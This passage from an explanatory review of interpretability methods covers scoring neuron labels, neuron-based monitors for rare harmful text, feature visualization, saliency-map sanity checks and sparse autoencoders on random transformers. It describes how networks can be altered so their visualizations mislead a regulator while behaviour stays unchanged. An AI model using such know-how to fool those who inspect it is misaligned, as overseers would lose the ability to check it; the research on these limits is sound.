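Other scores combine precision and recall, or also count the inputs where the neuron is silent and the concept is absent. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) compares several of these scores on simulated data. In one simulation, a neuron fires on 5% of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1%. Recall is 90% and accuracy, the share of inputs on which firing and concept agree, is 95%, but precision is only 1.8%. A useless label for a concept that never occurs would also have 95% accuracy, because the neuron is silent on 95% of inputs. Intersection over union, the number of inputs with both the concept and a firing divided by the number with either, is also 1.8%, so it reveals the problem.

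### What the guarantees cover

Yan and colleagues also prove how far a score on a sample can be from the true score. Suppose a researcher tries every concept in a list C on n randomly drawn inputs and picks the one with the highest accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. The list appears in the formula because trying more concepts gives more chances for one to fit by luck. The chosen concept can then be worse than the best one on the list by at most twice this amount.

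For 1,000 concepts, n = 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin for accuracy is 2.3 percentage points. For precision, n includes only the inputs on which the neuron fires. If it fires on 5% of the 10,000 inputs, n is 500 and the margin grows to about 10 points. For recall, n includes only the inputs that contain the concept. A concept with a frequency of 0.1% appears in about 10 of the 10,000 inputs, so the margin is 73 points, which is too wide to be useful. In their simulations, accuracy was also the quickest score to estimate, but it can be the least informative for a rare concept.

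The guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and to concepts on the list. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that really responds to markings specific to one hospital. As with Yarkoni's bad lot, if the markings are not on the list and they coincide with lung opacity in the sample, a larger sample of the same kind will only make the researcher more certain of the wrong label.

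Yan and colleagues address uncertainty about the sample by drawing many new samples from the original one, labelling the neuron each time, and reporting a set of possible concepts instead of just one. This is useful when several labels are nearly tied. But resampling a collection of recipes yields only recipes from that collection, so it cannot reveal the kind of change that Bolukbasi and colleagues found between collections.

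### How selective are neurons in current models?

Results from late 2026 are much more favourable to neurons than the early ones. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. A judge given a description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. For high activations, replacing the neuron with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This supports the descriptions and shows that even a very large search for top examples can miss stronger ones.

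The 95% figure is close to the one needed for monitoring, because the test includes passages on which the neuron fired. If those make up half the passages, 95% accuracy means that the judge accepts the description for at least 90% of the firings. This calculation doesn't require a base rate. However, the result applies only to firings of the strength tested, and Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe stronger firings more precisely. Random text is also easy to tell apart from the passages on which the neuron fires. A description like "legal language" may separate lawsuits from random web pages but not from contracts, on which the neuron might not fire.

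Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These shares also depend on how far down the range of activations one looks. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts the weaker responses as offshoots of one function, which is reasonable if the aim is to understand why the same neuron responds to all three, but they are false alarms in a monitor that labels the neuron "Titanic".

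Suppose one passage in 100,000 is about the Titanic and one in 1,000 is about another voyage. If the neuron fires on 90% of the Titanic passages and 10% of the others, only about 8% of its firings concern the Titanic. If a higher threshold kept half the Titanic passages and one in 1,000 of the others, the label would apply to 83% of the firings, but the monitor would miss half the Titanic passages.

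Tigges and colleagues offer a reason to prefer high thresholds. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in each pass through the model, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 2.9%, so weak firings seem to matter little to the output. The exact share depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. One expert is always active, and this test left it untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that expert and had to keep 12% of the active neurons to stay within the same rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token.

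inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but only when the test used tokens that the router had sent them. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method instead produced nearly the same selectivity. A neuron that sees mostly programming code has little opportunity to respond to poetry. This doesn't harm a monitor that runs with the router in place, but it means that the selectivity belongs partly to the routing. It may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai has yet to test Cammarata's 90% estimate directly.

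Shone and Dunlap studied selectivity by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against the view that neurons are uninterpretable mixtures of concepts. It doesn't limit how often a label describing the input could be wrong when the neuron fires, because a neuron can make the same contribution in response to very different texts, as their "John" neuron does.

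The most direct evidence about monitoring comes from the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They selected the neurons by their top examples, automated descriptions and effects on the output. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most attractive as detectors when labelled examples are scarce.

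### How much selectivity a rare concept requires

When a feature fires, its label is likely to apply if the false alarm rate is low compared with the frequency of the concept. In the first example, reducing false alarms from 5% of inputs without the concept to 0.1% would raise the chance that the label applies from 15% to 90%. But if the concept appeared in only one input in 100,000, as some kinds of dangerous behaviour might, the improved feature would be right less than 1% of the times it fired. Getting back to 90% would require a false alarm rate of about one in a million. A neuron described as having one main function may or may not have a false alarm rate that low.

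Combining features can help, much as Poldrack suggested that networks of brain regions might be more selective than single regions. If two features like the one in the table make independent errors, the probability that the label applies rises from 1% to 77% when both fire. But the second feature adds almost no information if the same misleading inputs activate both. For instance, fictional stories about fraud could easily activate every fraud feature in a model.

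A monitor can be useful even when this probability is low. If each check is quick, reviewing 585 emails to find 90 cases of fraud is far better than reading all 10,000. Automatically blocking the sender of every flagged email would be harder to justify, because 495 of those emails are not fraud. Calzavarini and Cevolani draw a related distinction between strong reverse inference, which justifies accepting a conclusion, and weak reverse inference, which identifies a hypothesis worth testing. A label from top examples is usually good enough for weak reverse inference.

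The simplest way to measure precision is to run the feature on the kind of text the monitor will process, take a random sample of its firings at the chosen threshold, and check whether the concept is present in each. This requires no separate estimate of the base rate, just as the 365 active comparisons in BrainMap gave 45% directly. Recall is harder to measure because the feature doesn't fire on the cases it misses. In the table, only 10 of the 9,415 inputs on which the feature did not fire contain the concept, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 940 of them to find each one.

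## What do optimised images show about a unit?

A researcher who searches for the photographs that activate a unit most strongly can find only what the collection contains. Feature visualization gets around this by building a new image. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the idea in 2009 under the name activation maximization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, treats it as an optimisation problem:

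x* = argmax a(θ, x)

Here x is an image, θ stands for the network's weights, and a(θ, x) is the activation of the chosen unit. The weights stay fixed while the optimiser changes the image.

### From noise to a picture

At each step, the optimiser calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* by starting from random noise and running 2,560 steps. The optimiser can target a neuron at one position, a whole channel or the score for a class.

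Optimising an image without further constraints produces mostly noise and fine repeating patterns, which activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. If the optimiser runs long enough, some of what the unit genuinely detects also appears, but the fine patterns dominate. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values seem to be part of the cause, because they create a checkerboard pattern in the gradients that pass back through them.

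Researchers therefore add constraints, which act as priors on the image. Some use a smoothness penalty, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, and others blur the image slightly at every step. Both methods remove noise, but they also remove sharp edges that the unit may respond to.

Another option is jitter, which shifts the image by a few pixels at random before each step. Olah and colleagues also rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%. Suppose a fine pattern gives the unit an activation of 10 when it lines up with the positions a layer samples, but 0 when it shifts by one pixel. A broader pattern gives 7 in both cases. Without jitter, the optimiser favours the fine pattern. If jitter makes the two alignments equally likely, the average activations are 5 and 7, so the optimiser favours the broader pattern. The final picture contains only patterns that still activate the unit after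 small movements, even if the unit is very sensitive to alignment.

The optimiser can also represent the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjust the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so Olah and colleagues scale the waves to make a step of a given size change broad shapes more than fine texture. They also remove the correlations between colours.

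The two-pixel unit that computes x₁ + 2x₂ shows how much this matters. An ordinary gradient step changes the pixels in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives a clear contrast. If we instead write the pixels as x₁ = 3u + v and x₂ = 3u − v, u controls their shared brightness and v controls the difference between them. The activation is then 9u − v, so a gradient step changes u by 9 for every −1 in v. The pixels change in the ratio 26 to 28, which looks almost uniform, even though the unit is the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their version of this change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also affects where it ends.

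Even the number of optimisation steps is a matter of judgement. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) chose between 6 and 512 steps for the pictures in one figure according to what looked best. They note that there is no principled way to decide.

### Several images for one unit

A single optimised image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images together and penalise similarity between them. For each image, they calculate how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, summed over all positions. The penalty is the cosine similarity between different images' sums. Because the sums ignore position, it is reduced more by differences in texture and content than by differences in layout.

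One picture of a GoogLeNet unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues added the penalty, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. The photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The images for one polysemantic unit showed cats, foxes and cars.

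Olah and colleagues warn that the penalty, by pushing the images to differ, can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. It may divide examples in unnatural ways. For example, for a unit that responds to balls, it did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls.

### Do the images help people predict activations?

Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimisation is that it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, nearly all its top photographs will show the rest of the dog as well, but an optimised image might show only eyes. People who have seen the optimised images should then be better at predicting what activates the unit.

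In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels from GoogLeNet (Inception V1). People saw reference images for a channel and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. One came from the photographs with the highest activations and the other from those with the lowest, which made the task as easy as possible.

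In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than others. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

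The optimised images were informative, but this task gives photographs an advantage. Someone who wrongly thinks the eye unit detects whole dogs will still choose the photograph with a dog in it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that depends more on knowing what causes the activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square in each. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the unit responds to eyes, the answer depends on whether the eyes are still visible, so thinking that it detects dogs is not enough.

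The study recruited 323 crowdworkers, and the main experiment assigned 50 to each of five conditions. Accuracy was 67% with optimised images. It was 60% with no references, presumably because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Two experts, the study's first authors, performed at a similar level.

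So people learned a little from optimised images about what caused the activation, but no more than they learned from photographs. The images may contain causal information that people can't extract, but that would still be a problem for a method meant to make units understandable to people. Both studies used a visualization method from 2017 and an old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported in 2023 that scale alone does not make vision models more interpretable, so newer networks are not necessarily easier to understand this way. A newer visualization method might still work better.

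### Different paths for photographs and optimised images

An optimised image explains how a unit responds to photographs only if the network processes both kinds of image in a similar way. The network may not do this, because optimised images look different from photographs at every stage of optimisation, from the initial noise to the final picture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier that distinguished the two with 99.5% accuracy.

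They used this difference to alter a copy of Inception V1. Its last-layer units responded to photographs almost exactly as before, but the optimised image for each unit now showed what a different unit detects. The researchers could also make a unit's optimised image show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They altered another network, ResNet-50, without using a classifier. They added components that stayed at zero for photographs but dominated the activation during optimisation, which was possible because optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

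A regulator therefore can't rely on these pictures if the network comes from a company with something to hide. Photographs don't solve this problem, because other researchers have manipulated which ones activate a unit most. But most networks contain no deliberate deception, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar separation in an ordinary Inception V1.

They chose units in its last layer, where each unit is known to respond to one class. For ten randomly chosen classes, they compared the activations for optimised images with those for photographs of the same class at every layer. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from lowest to highest, and rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

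The score was close to 0 in about the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimised image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the optimiser was raising the activation of a unit in the last layer. The unusual style of the images does not seem to fully explain the low scores, because photographs from two other datasets, one of which shared no classes with the training data, still had much higher same-class similarity in most layers.

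This is good evidence that the images reach the same output through different intermediate activations, but less direct evidence about whether they show the right cause. Photographs of aeroplanes tend to share a blue sky, so an image that isolated the aeroplane should score below 1 even if it were perfect. However, the middle layers respond to textures and parts of objects, and an accurate picture of an aeroplane should share at least some of these with photographs. The check can also miss errors. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass but whose visualization shows realistic cows on grass. The visualization would pass, although the cows are irrelevant.

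### What the maximum of a function leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much an optimised image can guarantee. Suppose an input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit computes a function f with values in the same range. A perfect visualization shows the inputs that activate the unit most and least, along with their activations, f_max and f_min. A decoder is any rule that uses this information to predict f(x) for every input x.

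One simple decoder always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max. Its error is never more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For any decoder and any neural network f, there is another neural network f′ with exactly the same visualization for which

max |f′(x) − prediction(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

The proof constructs two functions that share a visualization but disagree as much as possible somewhere else. In an example with a single input x, both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, the first function is 0 and the second is 1, but a decoder must give the same prediction p for both because their visualizations are the same. Its errors are p and 1 − p,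 so at least one is 0.5 or more.

Both functions consist of straight segments, so a large enough neural network can compute them exactly, and the result applies to neural networks as well as to arbitrary functions. The same pair shows that a decoder isn't even guaranteed to identify whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Knowing more about the function often helps little. The theorem holds even for functions that only ever rise, because both functions in the proof do. If f is convex, which means that it never curves downwards, the unavoidable error falls only to a quarter of the range. A visualization fully determines f if f is constant or is a straight line with one input. With two inputs, even a straight-line function can be ambiguous. For example, one unit might compute x₁, the brightness of the first pixel, and another 1 − x₂, the darkness of the second. Both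 reach their maximum for a bright pixel followed by a dark one, and their minimum for the reverse, so these images don't show which pixel each unit depends on. But if both pixels are bright, the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0.

Several diverse images could distinguish these two units, because the first unit stays at its maximum when the second pixel changes. But Geirhos and colleagues explain that the argument also applies to a fixed number of top images, including photographs, so it isn't a reason to prefer photographs.

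The theorem concerns the worst case, and it requires a decoder to predict the activation for every possible input, including meaningless noise. It's compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured, because people may guess correctly for the units that training usually produces. No one knows how often training produces units for which people guess wrong.

Tentative evidence suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found that, across 84 units, people's predictions were more accurate when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation (a correlation of −0.36). They found no relationship between accuracy and another measure of simplicity, how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line.

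### Optimised images and living neurons

In 2019, three groups of neuroscientists tested optimised images on the neurons that the images were supposed to explain. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice while the animals looked at 5,000 photographs. Overnight, they trained a network to predict the responses and optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. They showed these images to the same mice over the following days.

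In this experiment, the optimised images usually produced stronger responses than the alternatives. It could easily have failed, because the optimiser worked on a model of the neurons trained on photographs, which may be wrong about images that look very different. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their optimised image than to the best Gabor pattern, a blurred set of stripes that many theories treated as the ideal stimulus for this area. The difference was statistically significant for 93 neurons, and only 2 responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor pattern. For 114 of the 150 neurons, the optimised image also produced a stronger response than the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same size and position.

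In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a similar approach in V4, a later visual area in primates. Their images pushed the activity of chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also achieved some independent control over populations of neurons, although they describe the method as not yet perfect.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, optimised images without a model of the neuron. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys, an area that responds to complex objects. An image generator produced 40 pictures at a time from numerical codes. The computer kept the codes of the 10 pictures that made the neuron fire most, and altered and recombined all 40 codes to make 30 new ones. After up to 250 rounds, responses to the generated images had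 changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, almost always by becoming stronger. The strongest responses to generated images and to photographs differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of those the generated images produced the stronger response.

These neuroscience experiments confirm that the image drives the neuron. In an artificial network, checking this for a unit takes only a single forward pass. The experiments' success is therefore impressive evidence for the models of the brain, but it does not answer the objections that Geirhos and colleagues raise about artificial units.

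An optimised image also shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and ordinary scenes nearly always activate it much less. According to the model that Walker and colleagues built, only 1.6% of photographs activated a neuron more than half as much as its optimised image did, and only 0.04% reached three quarters of that activation.

Ponce and colleagues tested whether the generated images predict neurons' responses to new photographs. For neurons in three monkeys, they used an artificial network to find photographs that were similar to the final generated image, moderately similar or very different. The neurons responded more to the similar photographs than to the others, so the generated images did predict responses, but only coarsely. For one neuron, the closest matches were cats, dogs and monkeys, while the most different photographs showed places, textures and objects with long,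 straight edges. Predicting which of two monkey faces produces the stronger response would be much harder.

Ponce and colleagues also doubt that a neuron must have one best image. Repeated runs for the same neuron produced pictures that shared some features but differed in others. Changes in position, size and rotation also altered the neurons' ranking of generated images more than their ranking of photographs, so tests with optimised images may underestimate how well a neuron tolerates such changes. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later used synthesised images to find out which changes a neuron tolerates, extending the method of Walker and colleagues.

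### From a picture to a hypothesis

Olah and colleagues' argument about causes is more convincing as a reason to use optimised images to form hypotheses than as a reason to treat them as proof. If an optimised image contains only eyes, a researcher may suspect that the unit detects eyes rather than whole faces. The researcher can test this by measuring the unit's activation on new photographs, first with the eyes covered and then with the rest of the face covered instead.

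In the mouse experiments, the optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, which researchers might not have thought to test in an area known for responding to simple edges. Walker and colleagues then tested in the animals whether neurons responded to these images as predicted.

Olah and colleagues expected that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and saw it as one tool to combine with others. Geirhos and colleagues, whose findings are much more critical, still consider it useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis. They recommend always using it alongside other methods, including real examples. For a few units, such as the curve detectors in Inception V1, researchers have collected much fuller evidence.

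## Would the same explanation appear in an untrained network?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. The scan showed apparent signs of social emotion.

An fMRI analysis usually tests each voxel separately, so false positives add up. If a scan has 10,000 voxels and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass even when there is nothing to find. A correction for multiple comparisons limits these false positives by making each test stricter. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. A researcher who accepts a 5% chance of any false positive would require a significance level of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, for each voxel.

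The salmon experiment is a null test, in which researchers run an analysis on a system they know lacks the structure in question. It's useful because they don't need to know the correct result for a living brain. Interpretability researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a network either, but they can replace its weights with random numbers and run the same method again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Researchers can test image reconstruction in a similar way by shuffling the brain scans.

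### From the class score back to the pixels

Many heat-map methods start from a class score and send a signal back through the layers to the pixels. They differ in what they do at a ReLU unit. The ordinary gradient blocks the signal wherever the unit's input was negative, because a small change to that input would not affect the score. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, so researchers tried other rules. Deconvolution ignores the unit's input and blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal if either the input or the signal is negative.

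| Unit's input | Returning signal | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives the cleanest pictures of the three methods. But these pictures don't show the derivative of the score, so using them to explain the network requires some other justification.

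### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two null tests for heat maps. In the first, they randomised the weights of a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged. In the second, they trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones.

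Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the weights became random, and the same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the class. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network.

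*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that a bug in the code behind these results had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. The main finding held, because randomising the last layer still left the maps unchanged.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel. The other, integrated gradients, does something similar with the average gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in both kinds of map. But the signs of the values had changed, and when the comparison included signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The bird was still visible because both methods multiply by the image. Where the background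 is black, for example, the product is zero whatever the gradient is.

### Why a map can ignore the network

Guided backpropagation comes close to copying the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why for networks with random weights. Suppose, for example, that a patch of the image has the values (1, 0), and the network has the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter appears twice, once with an outgoing weight of 1 and once with −1.

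Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to the patch, because their weighted sums are positive. The gradient adds and subtracts each of these filters once, which gives (0, 0). With real random weights, the cancellation would be imperfect and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, so it adds (1, 1) and (1, −1) to get (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. Deconvolution also drops the negative signals but includes the filters that did not respond, so its sum is (0, 0) again.

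Nie and colleagues prove that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the image in this way if the network has enough random filters, no matter which class the map is supposed to explain. Recovery is much easier with small filters. A network with 64 filters that each read a small patch gave a clearer picture than one with 70,000 units that each read the whole image. Deconvolution also recovers the image if the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood and so mostly selects the filters that responded.

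The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks because their filters are not random. Training makes the early filters selective, so some patches, such as those without edges, may not appear in the map. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the result as partial recovery of the image. In one experiment, they changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two stayed almost the same.

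Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in methods that pass only positive "relevance" from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0), becomes (0.67, 0.33) after one layer and reaches (0.502, 0.498) after five. An explanation of "dog" starts as (0, 1) and reaches (0.498, 0.502) after five layers, so the two maps are practically identical.

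Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, which determine the predicted class, can then change only the overall size or sign of the map. For one image, a popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

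DeepLIFT was the only modified method Sixt and colleagues tested that avoided the problem. It lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, its maps converged too. The maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which had done well at ignoring suppressor variables, also converged. PatternNet's directions tend to line up with the main direction of variation in the data, which fits the earlier observation that its maps look like averages over the dataset. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) uses milder assumptions to extend the theory to methods the matrix argument does not cover, including guided backpropagation.

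### Is the randomisation test fair?

A heat map might look the same for a trained and an untrained network because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network and a trained one could both correctly respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed the test.

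This is compatible with the theory, because trained filters affect which patches guided backpropagation recovers. It also shows that the method can reveal something about a network. But a map could show which objects the filters detect without explaining why the network chose one class over another. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

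Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank explanation methods. Maps of independent random noise get excellent scores on structural similarity, a common measure of how much a map changes, so noisy methods such as the gradient have an advantage. They also argue that an accurate map should partly survive the randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random. In a network with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its weights, even the class scores can remain similar after a layer is randomised.

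They also blurred the parts of each image that a method's map marked as important, and on this test guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient. The two tests measure different things, so this result need not contradict the null test. If a photograph contains one object, an outline of the object will cover many of the pixels that matter, even if the method would draw the same outline for every class.

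These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are a weaker defense of a method that ignores the class. Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class and a random class in the same trained network, without scrambling anything. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Shared lower layers can account for some similarity, but near-identical maps can't explain why the network preferred one class. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and methods with unmodified gradients were sensitive to random weights.

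### A limit on attribution

A heat map that depends on the network's weights may still not answer the researcher's question. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2024 impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method assigns contributions that add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

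The theorem also assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave differently near an input while agreeing elsewhere, as neural networks are. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing on some simple questions about the model's behaviour near that input, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

With a single feature, completeness alone is enough to cause the problem. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and keeps rising. Another's rises from 0 to 2 halfway, falls back to 1 at the input, and keeps falling. The feature's attribution must be 1 in both cases, although increasing the feature slightly raises one output and lowers the other. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its sign shows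 whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the output, but it would be a poor guide to larger changes.

### Readable features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Some of these copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the model.

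For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features from the text that activated them. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. In Pythia-6.9B, the ROC curves used to compute this score overlapped for the trained and random models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often similar.

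In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the model could not recognise a repeated word. This control scored close to chance. The scoring procedure therefore gives high scores only to autoencoders trained on activations that the same token affects in a consistent way, and random weights are enough to produce such activations.

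In one randomised model, a feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in the name of the comic-book character Tony Stark. In an untrained model, another feature responded to "trainers" whether the word meant coaches, training equipment or shoes. The label "the word trainers" would predict that feature's activations very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features in random models remained concentrated on one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

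A random layer can preserve this kind of sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, h = Σ ρⱼwⱼ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wh = Σ ρⱼ(Wwⱼ), so the same few properties are present to the same degree, but along different directions. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but in small simulations random networks preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing it matters more in transformers.

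The result has limits, since the random models scored relatively poorly at the smallest sizes. Earlier work by Anthropic on a one-layer transformer also found that description scores separated trained from random weights, and another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues criticize average scores that count "the word trainers" as much as a more abstract concept. They do not conclude that autoencoders miss what training adds.

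A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones when a language model predicted activations from descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and when a single feature had to identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They also worked as well for changing one fact about a place without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

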